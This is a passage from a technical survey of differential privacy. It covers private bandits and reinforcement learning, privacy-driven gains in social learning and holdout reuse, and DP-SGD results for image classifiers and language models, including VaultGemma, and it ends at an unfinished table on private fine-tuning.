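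Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm satisfying joint DP can guarantee a competitive ratio above 1 − (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.73 at epsilon 1 and 0.52 at epsilon 0.1. This limit is for the worst case over all sequences, including short ones in which one person's request should decide what another receives. Over long sequences, their algorithms reach the same ratio as the best non-private ones, which is one half if, for example, a request can use at most twice the average budget per round.

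The algorithms multiply each action's resource use by a weight, subtract the result from the action's reward and pick the action with the largest difference. Only the weight and the remaining budget depend on earlier users, so only these need noise. The algorithms also hold part of the budget in reserve in case the noisy figure overstates what is left. When requests are independent draws from one population, a version that adds noise to each user's consumption has regret of order √T/ε and works in both the local and joint settings. A version for joint DP alone applies the tree mechanism to the running total and has regret of order √(T/ε). At an epsilon of 0.1, privacy multiplies √T by 10 in the first version and by 3.2 in the second, but Yang and colleagues have not shown that such a multiplier is unavoidable.

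They tested the algorithms on routing requests among AI models, with an epsilon of 10 and a δ of 0.01.

| Method | Guarantee | Average performance | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-based, running totals | none | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Best action now, ignoring later requests | none | 0.710 | 0.632 |
| Running totals with tree noise | joint DP | 0.879 | 0.834 |
| Noise on each user's consumption | joint or local DP | 0.801 | 0.665 |
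| Noise on users' rewards and costs as well | ordinary DP | 0.591 | 0.514 |

Even with privacy this weak, the method with ordinary DP did worse than a method that takes the best immediate action without planning ahead. Joint DP with tree noise lowered performance by about four percentage points.

### Linear contextual bandits

Most contextual bandit problems have too many contexts to learn about each one separately. The usual remedy is to describe each context-action pair by d features and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. The algorithm then has to learn only d weights.

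Shariff and Sheffet combined an optimistic algorithm of this kind with the tree mechanism and obtained regret of order d√T + d^(3/4) · √(T/ε) under joint DP. Both terms grow as √T, so the privacy term does not shrink relative to the other as T increases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, traced this persistent privacy term to how the algorithms measure the error of their estimates.

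If a feature is present in a share λ of people, there are about λT useful records after T rounds, and noise of scale 1/ε in their total gives an error of about 1/(λTε) in the feature's weight. The average squared error over all people is λ times the square of that, or 1/(λT²ε²), which becomes large when the feature is rare. But regret depends on the average absolute error, which is λ · 1/(λTε) = 1/(Tε). The λ cancels because the large errors affect few people. Over T rounds, this adds up to about 1/ε, however rare the feature is.

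Chen and colleagues controlled the absolute error, so privacy adds a term to the regret that does not grow with T, apart from logarithms. Their regret is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε when there are few actions, and d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε in general. With ten features, a million rounds and an epsilon of 0.1, the bound for few actions is about 3,500, while Shariff and Sheffet's is about 28,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general bound is about 103,000, so Shariff and Sheffet's is still better at this scale when there are many actions. Their older algorithm also works when an adversary chooses the contexts, while the newer ones need contexts drawn at random from a fixed population.

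Some added regret is unavoidable. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves that privacy forces regret of order d/ε even when all contexts are public and fixed and only the rewards are private. In the local model, the lower bound that Chen and colleagues list is d√T/ε. With ten features (d), a million rounds (T) and an epsilon of 0.1, this bound is 100,000, ten times its value at an epsilon of 1.

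### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation the next decision is made in. For example, a treatment changes a patient's health, and the doctor chooses the next treatment accordingly. The standard model has S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. An episode is the privacy unit, and is typically one person's whole course of treatment.

*Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (Richard, 2026) studies the tabular case, in which the algorithm learns about each state separately. Each person receives a policy, follows it and sends back a randomised report. With one step per episode, this is a contextual bandit with S contexts, A actions and K episodes. For ε ≤ 1, the optimal regret is of order S√(AK)/ε, apart from a factor of √(log A), compared with √(SAK) without privacy.

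Privacy multiplies regret by √S/ε. The factor of 1/ε is usual in the local model. The factor of √S arises because each person's report must also hide their context, so the algorithm cannot reliably match rewards to contexts. With 100 types of patient, five treatments, a million patients and an epsilon of 1, regret rises from about 22,000 to about 224,000, ignoring constant factors.

For longer episodes, Richard proved a lower bound of order HS√(AK)/ε and gave an algorithm with regret of order H²S²√(AK)/ε, both for epsilon up to 1. In this algorithm, each person reports one randomly chosen step instead of the whole episode. The report has one bit for every combination of state, yes/no reward and next state. The bit for the combination that occurred is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Protecting one step takes much less noise than protecting H steps.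 Together with policies that fix a single action for each state, this lowers the previous upper bound by a factor of √A. A tighter analysis lowers it by a further factor of H.

The remaining gap between the bounds is a factor of HS, which is 1,000 for 100 states and ten steps. With five actions and an epsilon of 1, the upper bound falls below the total reward available only after about 50 billion episodes. The algorithm is suited only to strong privacy. As epsilon grows, its bound levels off at H²S²√(AK), far above the non-private H√(SAK). An older method has a better bound once epsilon exceeds H√A.

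Joint DP is less costly here too, and linear features remove the dependence on S except in logarithms. He (2026), in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, lets each person have different preferences, which may react to the system's earlier public outputs. After each episode the algorithm sees the person's full reward function, including rewards for actions it did not take. With d and H fixed, its regret is of order

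K^(3/4) + K^(5/8)/√ε + K^(1/2)/ε

and the first term is the same as for the non-private algorithm on which He builds.

The main difficulty is that each policy update re-evaluates all past episodes, so one person's data enters many noisy releases. The algorithm limits the number of releases by updating the policy only once every √(d³K) episodes, where d is the number of features and K is the total number of episodes. With ten features and a million episodes, that makes about 32 updates. The algorithm reacts more slowly to new data but needs much less noise at each update.

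If we ignore constants and logarithms and assume ten features and ten steps per episode, the privacy terms fall below the leading term after about 100,000 episodes at an epsilon of 0.1 and about a billion at 0.01. The whole bound drops below the largest possible regret only after tens of millions of episodes, so privacy is not the main obstacle at an epsilon of 0.1. K^(3/4) is also not the best non-private rate, since two groups reached √K in 2024 for problems where the same features describe both rewards and transitions. A privacy term of K^(5/8)/√ε would be larger than √K at any epsilon up to 1. One of the √K methods re-evaluates past data in every episode, so a direct private version would have to release noisy statistics K times instead of a few dozen.

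## Settings in which privacy costs nothing or speeds learning

In the bounds so far, privacy adds error or regret, or at best leaves the leading term unchanged, as for bandits with nearly equal arms. A few results seem to contradict this trade-off. In one, noise added for privacy makes a group learn faster. In another, a standard algorithm is both private and optimal. In a third, differential privacy (DP) makes conclusions drawn from data more reliable. How far each result contradicts the trade-off depends on what the private method is compared with.

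### Herding

*Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (Liu and Rahimian, 2025) studies people who judge the same question in turn. Its main example is a company testing an AI assistant that is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each employee uses it, forms a private impression, reads all earlier recommendations and then recommends for or against it. The impression is sensitive because it may reveal that the employee struggles with new tools or has a job that is easy to automate.

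Suppose each impression is either good or bad and is right 70% of the time. If the first two employees recommend the assistant, a third with a bad impression has two pieces of evidence in favour and one against, so they recommend it too. Everyone after them reasons the same way, so later recommendations add no information. Economists call this herding, or an information cascade. It starts once one side leads by two, and the herd is wrong 15.5% of the time, however many employees follow.

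Stronger privacy can make the herd's decision more accurate, because randomised response makes each recommendation weaker evidence and herding can therefore start later. By Liu and Rahimian's formulas, when epsilon falls from 1.2 to 1.1, the lead needed to start herding rises from two to three, the average number of recommendations before herding rises from 3.8 to 8.1, and the chance that the herd is right rises from 71% to 77%.

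Even so, no epsilon gives higher accuracy than the 84.5% achieved without privacy. A herd starts when the public evidence first outweighs one private impression. One recommendation earlier, that evidence was worth at most one impression, and a recommendation with privacy noise adds less than one more. A herd under privacy therefore rests on less than two impressions' worth of evidence, compared with exactly two without privacy.

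### Smooth randomised response

The result changes when impressions vary in strength. Liu and Rahimian model each impression as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of +1 if the assistant is useful or −1 if it is not. They measure the public evidence by the log-odds ℓ that the assistant is useful, given all recommendations so far. An employee recommends it if their impression s is above the threshold t = −σ²ℓ/2. A strong enough impression can outweigh any majority, so herding never becomes permanent, but contrary recommendations become extremely rare.

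In smooth randomised response, the reporting software flips a recommendation with probability

½ · exp(−ε · |s − t|)

The report is equally likely to be either recommendation when the impression is at the threshold, but the software almost never changes the recommendation when the impression is far from it. This satisfies metric DP, which allows the probability of any report to differ between two impressions s and s′ by at most a factor of exp(ε · |s − s′|). At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7 for impressions one unit apart and 20 for impressions three units apart. Ordinary DP would apply the same limit to every pair.

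After n reports, the public evidence is about 2 log n/(εσ²) with privacy, but grows only as √(log n) without it, because the noise affects a right majority and a wrong one differently. Suppose σ = 1 and the log-odds have reached 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the assistant is useful. The threshold is then −5. Without noise, the chance of a contrary recommendation is about one in a billion if the assistant is useful and 0.003% if it is not. One more favourable recommendation is almost certain either way, so it adds only 0.00003 to the log-odds.

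With smooth noise at epsilon 1, the chance of a contrary report is 0.2% if the assistant is useful and 1.5% if it is not. The chance is higher for a useless assistant because impressions of it lie closer to the threshold, where the software flips more reports. A favourable report adds 0.013 to the log-odds, about 400 times as much as before. The occasional contrary report subtracts 2, but on average the evidence still grows nearly 300 times faster than before.

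In the long run, evidence grows faster with a smaller epsilon. But a company that stops at a fixed level of confidence does best with an intermediate epsilon, because very noisy reports slow the early stages. Evidence grows faster still, as n^(1/4), when epsilon is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across people. In that case, as confidence rises, most of the new evidence comes from people with an epsilon near zero.

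### Where the gain comes from

The non-private baseline leaves most of the employees' information unused. A recommendation reduces an impression to one bit, and once a majority has formed, that bit hardly depends on the impression. If employees based their recommendations only on their own impressions, the recommendations would remain informative.

| What employees report | Privacy | Employees needed |
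|---|---|---|
| Full impression | none | 6 |
| Vote on own impression only | none | 9 |
| Vote on own impression only, randomised response | ordinary local DP, epsilon 1 | 51 |
| Recommendation, smooth randomised response | metric DP, epsilon 1 | 190 |
| Recommendation | none | 16,000 |

*Approximate number of employees until the odds reach 22,000 to 1, for σ = 1. The figure for smooth randomised response uses Liu and Rahimian's approximation for high confidence levels. The others are calculated directly from the normal distribution.*

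The gain therefore comes from correcting an inefficient baseline. Smooth randomised response reduces the number of employees needed from about 16,000 to 190, but independent votes need only nine without privacy and 51 with ordinary randomised response. The ordinary version's guarantee is stronger than the smooth version's for impressions more than one unit apart and weaker for closer ones. The software must already have each impression to calculate the flipping probability, so it could release independent votes instead. Liu and Rahimian also cite a finding that mild overconfidence speeds up learning, because overconfident people rely more on their own impressions.

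The comparison with herding still matters where people insist on taking earlier opinions into account. There, the noise helps the company decide but makes some individual recommendations wrong. If reporting continued forever, infinitely many reports would be wrong, although their share of all reports would approach zero.

### Policy optimisation with a private regression step

*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studies contextual bandits in which each user's context and losses are independent draws from one population. The algorithm has a finite list of F prediction rules, one of which gives the true expected loss of every action in every context. Policy optimisation starts by choosing among the A actions with equal probability. After each round, it fits a prediction rule to the data so far, multiplies each action's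 probability by exp(−η · predicted loss), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

The algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order √(AT log F), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs of this rate needed a bonus for rarely tried actions, but Attias and colleagues show that the gradual updates already provide enough exploration. An action that looks bad keeps a probability of order 1/A long enough for the regression to correct a mistaken prediction.

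Neither the gradual updates nor the random choice of actions makes the algorithm private. Privacy comes from a modified version that works in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and keeps one policy throughout each batch. At the end of a batch, it picks a prediction rule f at random with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · L(f)/2)

where L(f) is the rule's total squared error on that batch. This is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to make a private choice from a list. Changing one record changes L(f) by at most 1, so the choice satisfies DP at this ε, by the same reasoning as for a single pick in multiplicative weights. Each record is used in only one fit, so privacy losses do not add up across batches.

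The guarantee is pure DP in the central model for every epsilon above zero. The privacy unit is one user's context and losses, and each user takes part once. The guarantee covers the published prediction rules and policies but not the actions, which stay secret. If each user sees their own action, the algorithm satisfies joint DP. If all the actions were published, Shariff and Sheffet's impossibility result would apply, and regret would grow in proportion to T.

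Privacy multiplies the regret bound by a factor of order 1 + 1/√ε. In the proof, the bound on the squared prediction error is proportional to 10 + 4/ε, compared with 10 for ordinary least squares, and regret grows with the square root of that bound. The private regret bound is therefore about 18% higher than the non-private one at ε = 1, 2.2 times as high at 0.1 and 6.4 times as high at 0.01. This factor does not shrink as T grows, whereas the relative increase in regret from privacy does shrink in the linear bandits of Chen and colleagues. "Optimal" thus means that for a fixed ε, regret grows with T at the best non-private rate.

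Attias and colleagues also ran private versions of several bandit algorithms on 100 classification datasets, with epsilon set to 8, 4, 2 or 1 and delta to 10⁻⁵. They replaced the exponential mechanism with faster methods that add noise to linear or logistic regression. Every algorithm's loss rose as epsilon fell. Policy optimisation with an exploration bonus beat each competing bandit algorithm on roughly 70% to 95% of the datasets, so extra exploration helped in practice even though the theorem does not require it.

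### Differential privacy as protection against overfitting

An analyst can test a model on a holdout set of records kept out of training. The first score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new cases. But if the analyst uses that score to decide what to try next, later models start to fit chance patterns in the holdout set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of holdout reuse with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 features. The labels were coin tosses, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. Its measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

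Differential privacy limits overfitting through stability, as in the analysis of noisy gradient descent. Replacing one record with a new person's has only a limited effect on which model a private algorithm chooses. On average, the model's accuracy on the records used to choose it can therefore exceed its accuracy on new people by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. This limit is about five percentage points at ε = 0.05. At ε = 1 it is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

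Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) extended this argument in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, from a guarantee that holds on average to one that holds with high probability for a whole sequence of questions. Suppose an analyst asks for k averages, each of a quantity between 0 and 1, and wants every answer to be within α of the population value. Setting epsilon to about α controls the overfitting. By advanced composition, the noise on each answer is then about √k/(nα), which is below α once n exceeds √k/α².

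| How the analyst asks 10,000 questions | Records needed | For α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance, exact answers | log k/α² | 3,700 |
| Each may depend on earlier answers, private answers | √k/α² | 40,000 |
| Each may depend on earlier answers, exact answers | k/α² | 4,000,000 |

*Constants and some logarithmic factors left out.*

When an analyst's questions depend on earlier answers, private answers cut the number of records needed by a factor of 100. An analyst who can fix all the questions in advance does better with exact answers, because the noise then only reduces accuracy.

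Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that the number of adaptive questions answered accurately can be exponential in n. The methods that achieve this are slow, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² questions from an adversary who knows the population.

The 2015 holdout paper avoids this limit by answering an easier question. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise and deducts one from a budget of overfitted questions. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in n, as long as fewer than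 about n² of them overfit. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. In a second experiment, with 20 informative features, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. The theorem requires about 8.4 million holdout records for 10,000 questions, with an error of at most 0.05, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted question. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the theorem requires and note that the theorem's settings are not meant for direct use.

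Methods that do not satisfy DP can also protect against overfitting. The same paper describes one that gives exact yes/no answers and stops after a set number of failed checks. It works because few sequences of answers are possible. Like DP, it limits what the analyst learns about the sample. Both methods keep training accuracy close to test accuracy, but neither makes a model more accurate. A model that always predicts the same label has almost no gap between the two, but it may be useless.

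### Same rate, same accuracy and better accuracy

An unchanged leading rate means that error shrinks, or regret grows, with the amount of data in the same way with and without privacy. The private and non-private values can still differ by any constant factor, including the 2.2 for policy optimisation at epsilon 0.1.

A claim that privacy adds no error at a given sample size is stronger, because it concerns the error a data holder gets with the records they actually have. The survey of 10,000 people comes close to meeting it, since noise at epsilon 1 in the central model raises the expected squared error by only 0.08%.

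No private method can beat the best non-private one on the same data, because an analyst with no duty to protect privacy can still run the private algorithm. The gains in social learning and holdout reuse are improvements over particular non-private methods, namely recommendations that follow the herd and exact answers to adaptive questions.

Privacy can still produce a real gain if it changes the data, for example by leading more people to take part or answer honestly. In one version of Liu and Rahimian's model, employees report only if the company's epsilon is no higher than the largest they will accept. If those limits are spread evenly between 0 and 5, 80% of employees take part at epsilon 1 and 40% at epsilon 3. When the model penalizes waiting for reports, an intermediate epsilon is best. The size of the gain depends on how strongly participation responds to epsilon, which Liu and Rahimian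 assume rather than measure.

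## Experiments on training neural networks with privacy

For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, researchers measure the accuracy lost to privacy by training similar networks with and without it. Nearly all of these experiments use DP-SGD or a close variant. Unless stated otherwise, the privacy unit is one training example and delta is 10⁻⁵ or smaller.

### How DP-SGD runs in practice

Martín Abadi and colleagues gave DP-SGD its usual form for neural networks in 2016. At each of T steps, the program puts every one of the n training examples into the batch independently, with the same small probability, so a batch has b examples on average. It clips any example's gradient that is longer than a chosen length C, and then makes a noisy update:

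w ← w − η · [ (1/b) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/b) · ξ ]

Here w is the list of the model's d adjustable numbers, η is the step size, σ is the noise multiplier, and ξ is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If nearly all gradients are longer than C, changing C has the same effect as changing η, so many researchers set C to 1 and tune η.

A program called a privacy accountant takes σ, b/n, T and delta and computes an upper bound on epsilon. In practice the analyst fixes epsilon first and uses the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets it. The bound covers every intermediate model as well as the last one, so averaging the models from many steps uses no extra privacy budget. Accountants have become more exact, so a newer one can give a smaller epsilon for the same training run. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private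 Image Classification*, ask researchers to report which accountant they used, because an improvement that comes from a better accountant can be mistaken for one that comes from a better training method.

Clipping also rules out some standard network designs. Batch normalisation, which most image networks used until recently, rescales each image's internal values by the average over the whole batch. Each image therefore affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits one image's influence. Private image networks use group normalisation instead, which rescales values within a single image.

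### Why large batches help

One example can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, whatever the batch size b. Dividing by b shrinks the noise on the average, so with the same noise multiplier σ, a batch ten times as large gives a tenth of the noise. A larger batch is also more likely to contain any given example, so σ must rise to keep the same guarantee. The increase is small at first, but once b reaches about n · √(ε/T), σ has to rise in proportion to b, and larger batches no longer reduce the noise. For a million records, 10,000 steps and an epsilon of 1, this happens at a batch size of about 10,000. The threshold has the same form as the minimum batch size in the convex analysis of noisy gradient descent.

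*Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification*, an early paper from Google Research, tested larger batches on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The batch grew from 1,024 to 65,536 images and the number of passes through the data from 10 to 640, so the number of steps stayed the same. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, while epsilon fell by a factor of almost 15,000, from 980 million to 67,000, though even the lower value gives no real protection. Training with the largest batch took 64 times as much computation.

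### Training image classifiers from scratch

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. In early 2022, the best accuracy on it with differential privacy and no extra data was 71.7%, at an epsilon of 7.5. Many researchers expected large networks to do badly with differential privacy, because the total size of the added noise grows with the number of parameters. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% at an epsilon of 8 with a 40-layer network. The same network gets over 95% without differential privacy.

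Most of the improvement came from the training recipe. At epsilon 8, the starting version classified 50.8% of held-out images correctly. Group normalisation raised accuracy to 66.3%, and increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised it to 70.0%. Rescaling the network's weights added another point. Training on 16 cropped or mirrored copies of each image then raised accuracy to 78.4%. The program averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so each image still contributes one gradient of length at most C and the noise stays the same. Averaging the models from successive training steps raised accuracy to 79.7%. Together, these changes added 29 points at a fixed epsilon, more than the 25-point difference between epsilon 1 and epsilon 8 in the final results.

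The best network also depends on epsilon. At epsilon 1, De and colleagues got 56.8%, while Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had already reached 60.3% in 2021 with a small model on hand-designed image features. A small model finishes learning in few steps, which suits a tight privacy budget. But theirs reaches only 71% without privacy, and the larger networks are more accurate from epsilon 3 onwards.

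Accuracy falls far more on ImageNet. De and colleagues got 32.4% at epsilon 8 with a network that reaches about 76% without privacy. Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025), in *DP-MicroAdam*, raised this to 38.1%, just below the 2023 record of 39.2% that they cite. Their method updates only the 1% or so of parameters with the largest noisy gradients and carries the rest of each gradient over to later steps. A real signal builds up over many steps until it is large enough to trigger an update, while the noise partly cancels.

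Recent work on CIFAR-10 compares training methods on lighter set-ups and is not aimed at beating the 2022 figures. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) draws the noise so that later steps cancel part of what earlier steps added. At epsilon 8, this raised accuracy from 64% to about 70%, compared with 84% for the same set-up without DP. On chest X-rays, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to between 64% and 66%, compared with 73.6% without DP. In both cases, the method recovered roughly a third of the accuracy lost to DP.

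### Fine-tuning a publicly pretrained model

Accuracy is much higher when the network is first trained on public images without DP, then fine-tuned on the private images in a shorter second round of training. The network has already learned useful features by then, so it needs fewer noisy steps.

| Private data | Public pretraining data | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.4 | 73.5 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
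| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 81.8 | 79.2 | 74.7 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet | none | 32.4 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 4 billion Google images | 86.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 84.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from De and colleagues.*

The network in the last row reached 88.5% accuracy when fine-tuned without DP. Fine-tuning with DP lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points at an epsilon of 8, and by less than five even at an epsilon of 0.5.

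In 2025, Hudişteanu and colleagues reported accuracies of up to 97.1% on CIFAR-10 and 83.6% on CIFAR-100, also at epsilon 8, compared with 98.5% and 90.5% without DP. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each, which helps explain why accuracy fell by seven points there and by little more than one on CIFAR-10. Larger pretrained models lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the smallest of the three models lost 13 points and the largest lost seven, even though the noise vector is longer for a larger model.

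### Does public pretraining hide the cost?

In a 2024 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini argued that such results make private learning look better than it is, partly because the public images in these benchmarks resemble the private ones. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain everyday objects, whereas hospital scans resemble neither. Tramèr and Kamath later helped test this in the benchmark study by Mokhtari and colleagues. One large model trained on web images scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10 without using any of the CIFAR-10 training images, which amounts to an epsilon of zero. A high score on CIFAR-10 after private fine-tuning is thus weak evidence that the model learned much from the private data.

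The same model did little better than guessing on medical images. The study measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. The model's AUC was 59.1% on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and 50.7% on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs of people with diabetes.

Pretraining on ImageNet nevertheless helped with both kinds of scan once the network had been fine-tuned on them.

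| Private data | Training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS | ImageNet, then fine-tuning | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| CheXpert | from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert | ImageNet, then fine-tuning | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

*AUC in per cent for the same type of network, from Mokhtari and colleagues.*

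On EyePACS, pretraining improved a poor classifier by 23 points at epsilon 8 and by 22 points without DP, so the loss from DP fell only slightly, from 4.3 points to 2.8. On the chest X-rays, pretraining made almost no difference without DP but cut the loss from DP from 8.6 points to 5.0. The benefit was smaller at low epsilon. When only a linear classifier was trained on top, hand-designed features that use no public data scored 77.4% on CheXpert at epsilon 1, matching or beating the pretrained networks.

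These gaps may also understate the accuracy lost to DP, because the study's classifiers are weak even without it. The best published non-private AUC on EyePACS is 95.1%, more than 14 points above the best private figure in the table. On CheXpert, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet has given 89.2% at epsilon 8, compared with 93.7% for the best non-private result.

The training techniques that worked well on CIFAR-10 only partly carried over to CheXpert and EyePACS. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS, which has a sixth as many images. With a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches leave too few training steps on a dataset that small. Extra copies of each image mostly helped on CheXpert but mostly hurt on EyePACS.

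The other complaint is that calling a fine-tuned model "private" is misleading when DP does not protect its pretraining data. Images and text from the web can contain personal information. A model may memorise someone's phone number during pretraining, and later training with DP does not erase it.

A hospital that fine-tunes a published model with DP can reasonably argue that the web data used in pretraining is exposed whether or not the hospital uses the model, and that the DP guarantee still limits what the fine-tuned model reveals about the hospital's patients. The hospital only has to state which data the guarantee covers. The company that trained the original model can't make this argument. If it wants to protect everyone whose data it used, it has to pretrain with DP too.

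### Scaling laws for private pretraining

Pretraining a language model takes so much computation that developers choose the model size and batch size in advance, using formulas called scaling laws that they fit to smaller runs. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for training with DP. They used BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In their set-up, each person contributes one text sequence.

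The loss depends on the size of the model, the number of steps, the batch size, the amount of data and epsilon, which are too many to test in every combination. McKenna and colleagues combined the last three into the noise-batch ratio σ/b, which is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient when C is 1. This works because privacy noise usually far outweighs the randomness from the choice of examples. Two runs with the same ratio should therefore learn about equally well, even if one has a larger batch and a smaller epsilon than the other.

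McKenna and colleagues trained each model with a batch size of 1,024, once without noise and at 18 noise levels, with the ratio of noise to batch size ranging from 1/64 down to about one ten-millionth. They tried three learning rates in the runs with noise and recorded the loss every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps. They then smoothed the results and interpolated between them to predict the loss for any model size, number of steps and ratio. A privacy accountant calculates the ratio needed for any choice of epsilon, batch size and dataset size, so the same training runs can be used to predict the loss for budgets that nobody has tried. One weakness is the fixed batch size, which they expect makes them underestimate the benefit of larger batches.

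The best private models were at least ten times smaller than the best non-private ones trained with the same amount of computation. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without. The computation saved by training a smaller model goes into larger batches. A common rule for non-private training is 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For epsilons between 1 and 10, good private runs used between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

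Following the non-private rules therefore wastes a lot of computation. McKenna and colleagues compared three ways of using 10¹⁹ operations to train on data from 10 million people. One was a large model with a batch size of 1,295, close to what non-private laws recommend, and it did badly at most epsilons. The others were a medium model with a batch size of about 16,000 and a tiny one with a batch size of about 283,000. A run with the best settings matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation, and matched the large model with less than a hundredth.

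Extra computation can also stop lowering the loss, which doesn't happen without DP. With 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the loss stops improving at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. After that, a larger batch no longer lowers the noise-batch ratio and more steps require more noise, so only more people or a larger epsilon would help.

An epsilon of 1,000 offers no meaningful protection against an attacker who wants to know whether someone's data was used. Yet at that setting, the best ratio of text to parameters behaved more like the ratio at epsilon 1 than like the ratio for training without noise.

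### VaultGemma

McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a model with a billion parameters at its best settings would take 10²³ operations, data from about a billion people and an epsilon of around 10. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a model of that size, which Google released that year.

The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person, which made the small epsilon practical. The training text has 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so n is more than ten times the billion people in the estimate. But the guarantee covers only one sequence at a time, and a long document can fill several. The developers also included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. For a short document that appears seven times, the guarantee weakens to an epsilon of 14.

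VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. For each batch, 2,048 chips each processed a few sequences at a time and added up the clipped gradients over 64 rounds before the update. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, which amounts to four passes through the data and about 53,000 tokens per parameter, within the range recommended based on the scaling laws. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

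The batch had to be so large to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. With the reported noise multiplier of 0.614 and a billion parameters, the noise on the average gradient has a total length of about 0.04 times C. With a batch of 1,024 and the same multiplier, it would be about 19 times C, while the average gradient can never be longer than C.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
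|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*Scores in per cent, from *VaultGemma*. Only VaultGemma was trained with DP.*

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. That is roughly right for ARC-Easy and TriviaQA, but GPT-2, from 2019, scores well above VaultGemma on HellaSwag. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from improvements in Gemma 3 unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

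No larger language model pretrained with DP seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first such model with a billion parameters. In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used it to study private pretraining, and found that it made more factual errors than non-private Gemma models.

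### Fine-tuning language models at epsilon 3, 5 and 8

Most organisations will fine-tune an existing language model rather than pretrain one. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. The training data mixed three tasks, including MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33.

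| Model | Without DP | ε = 8 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
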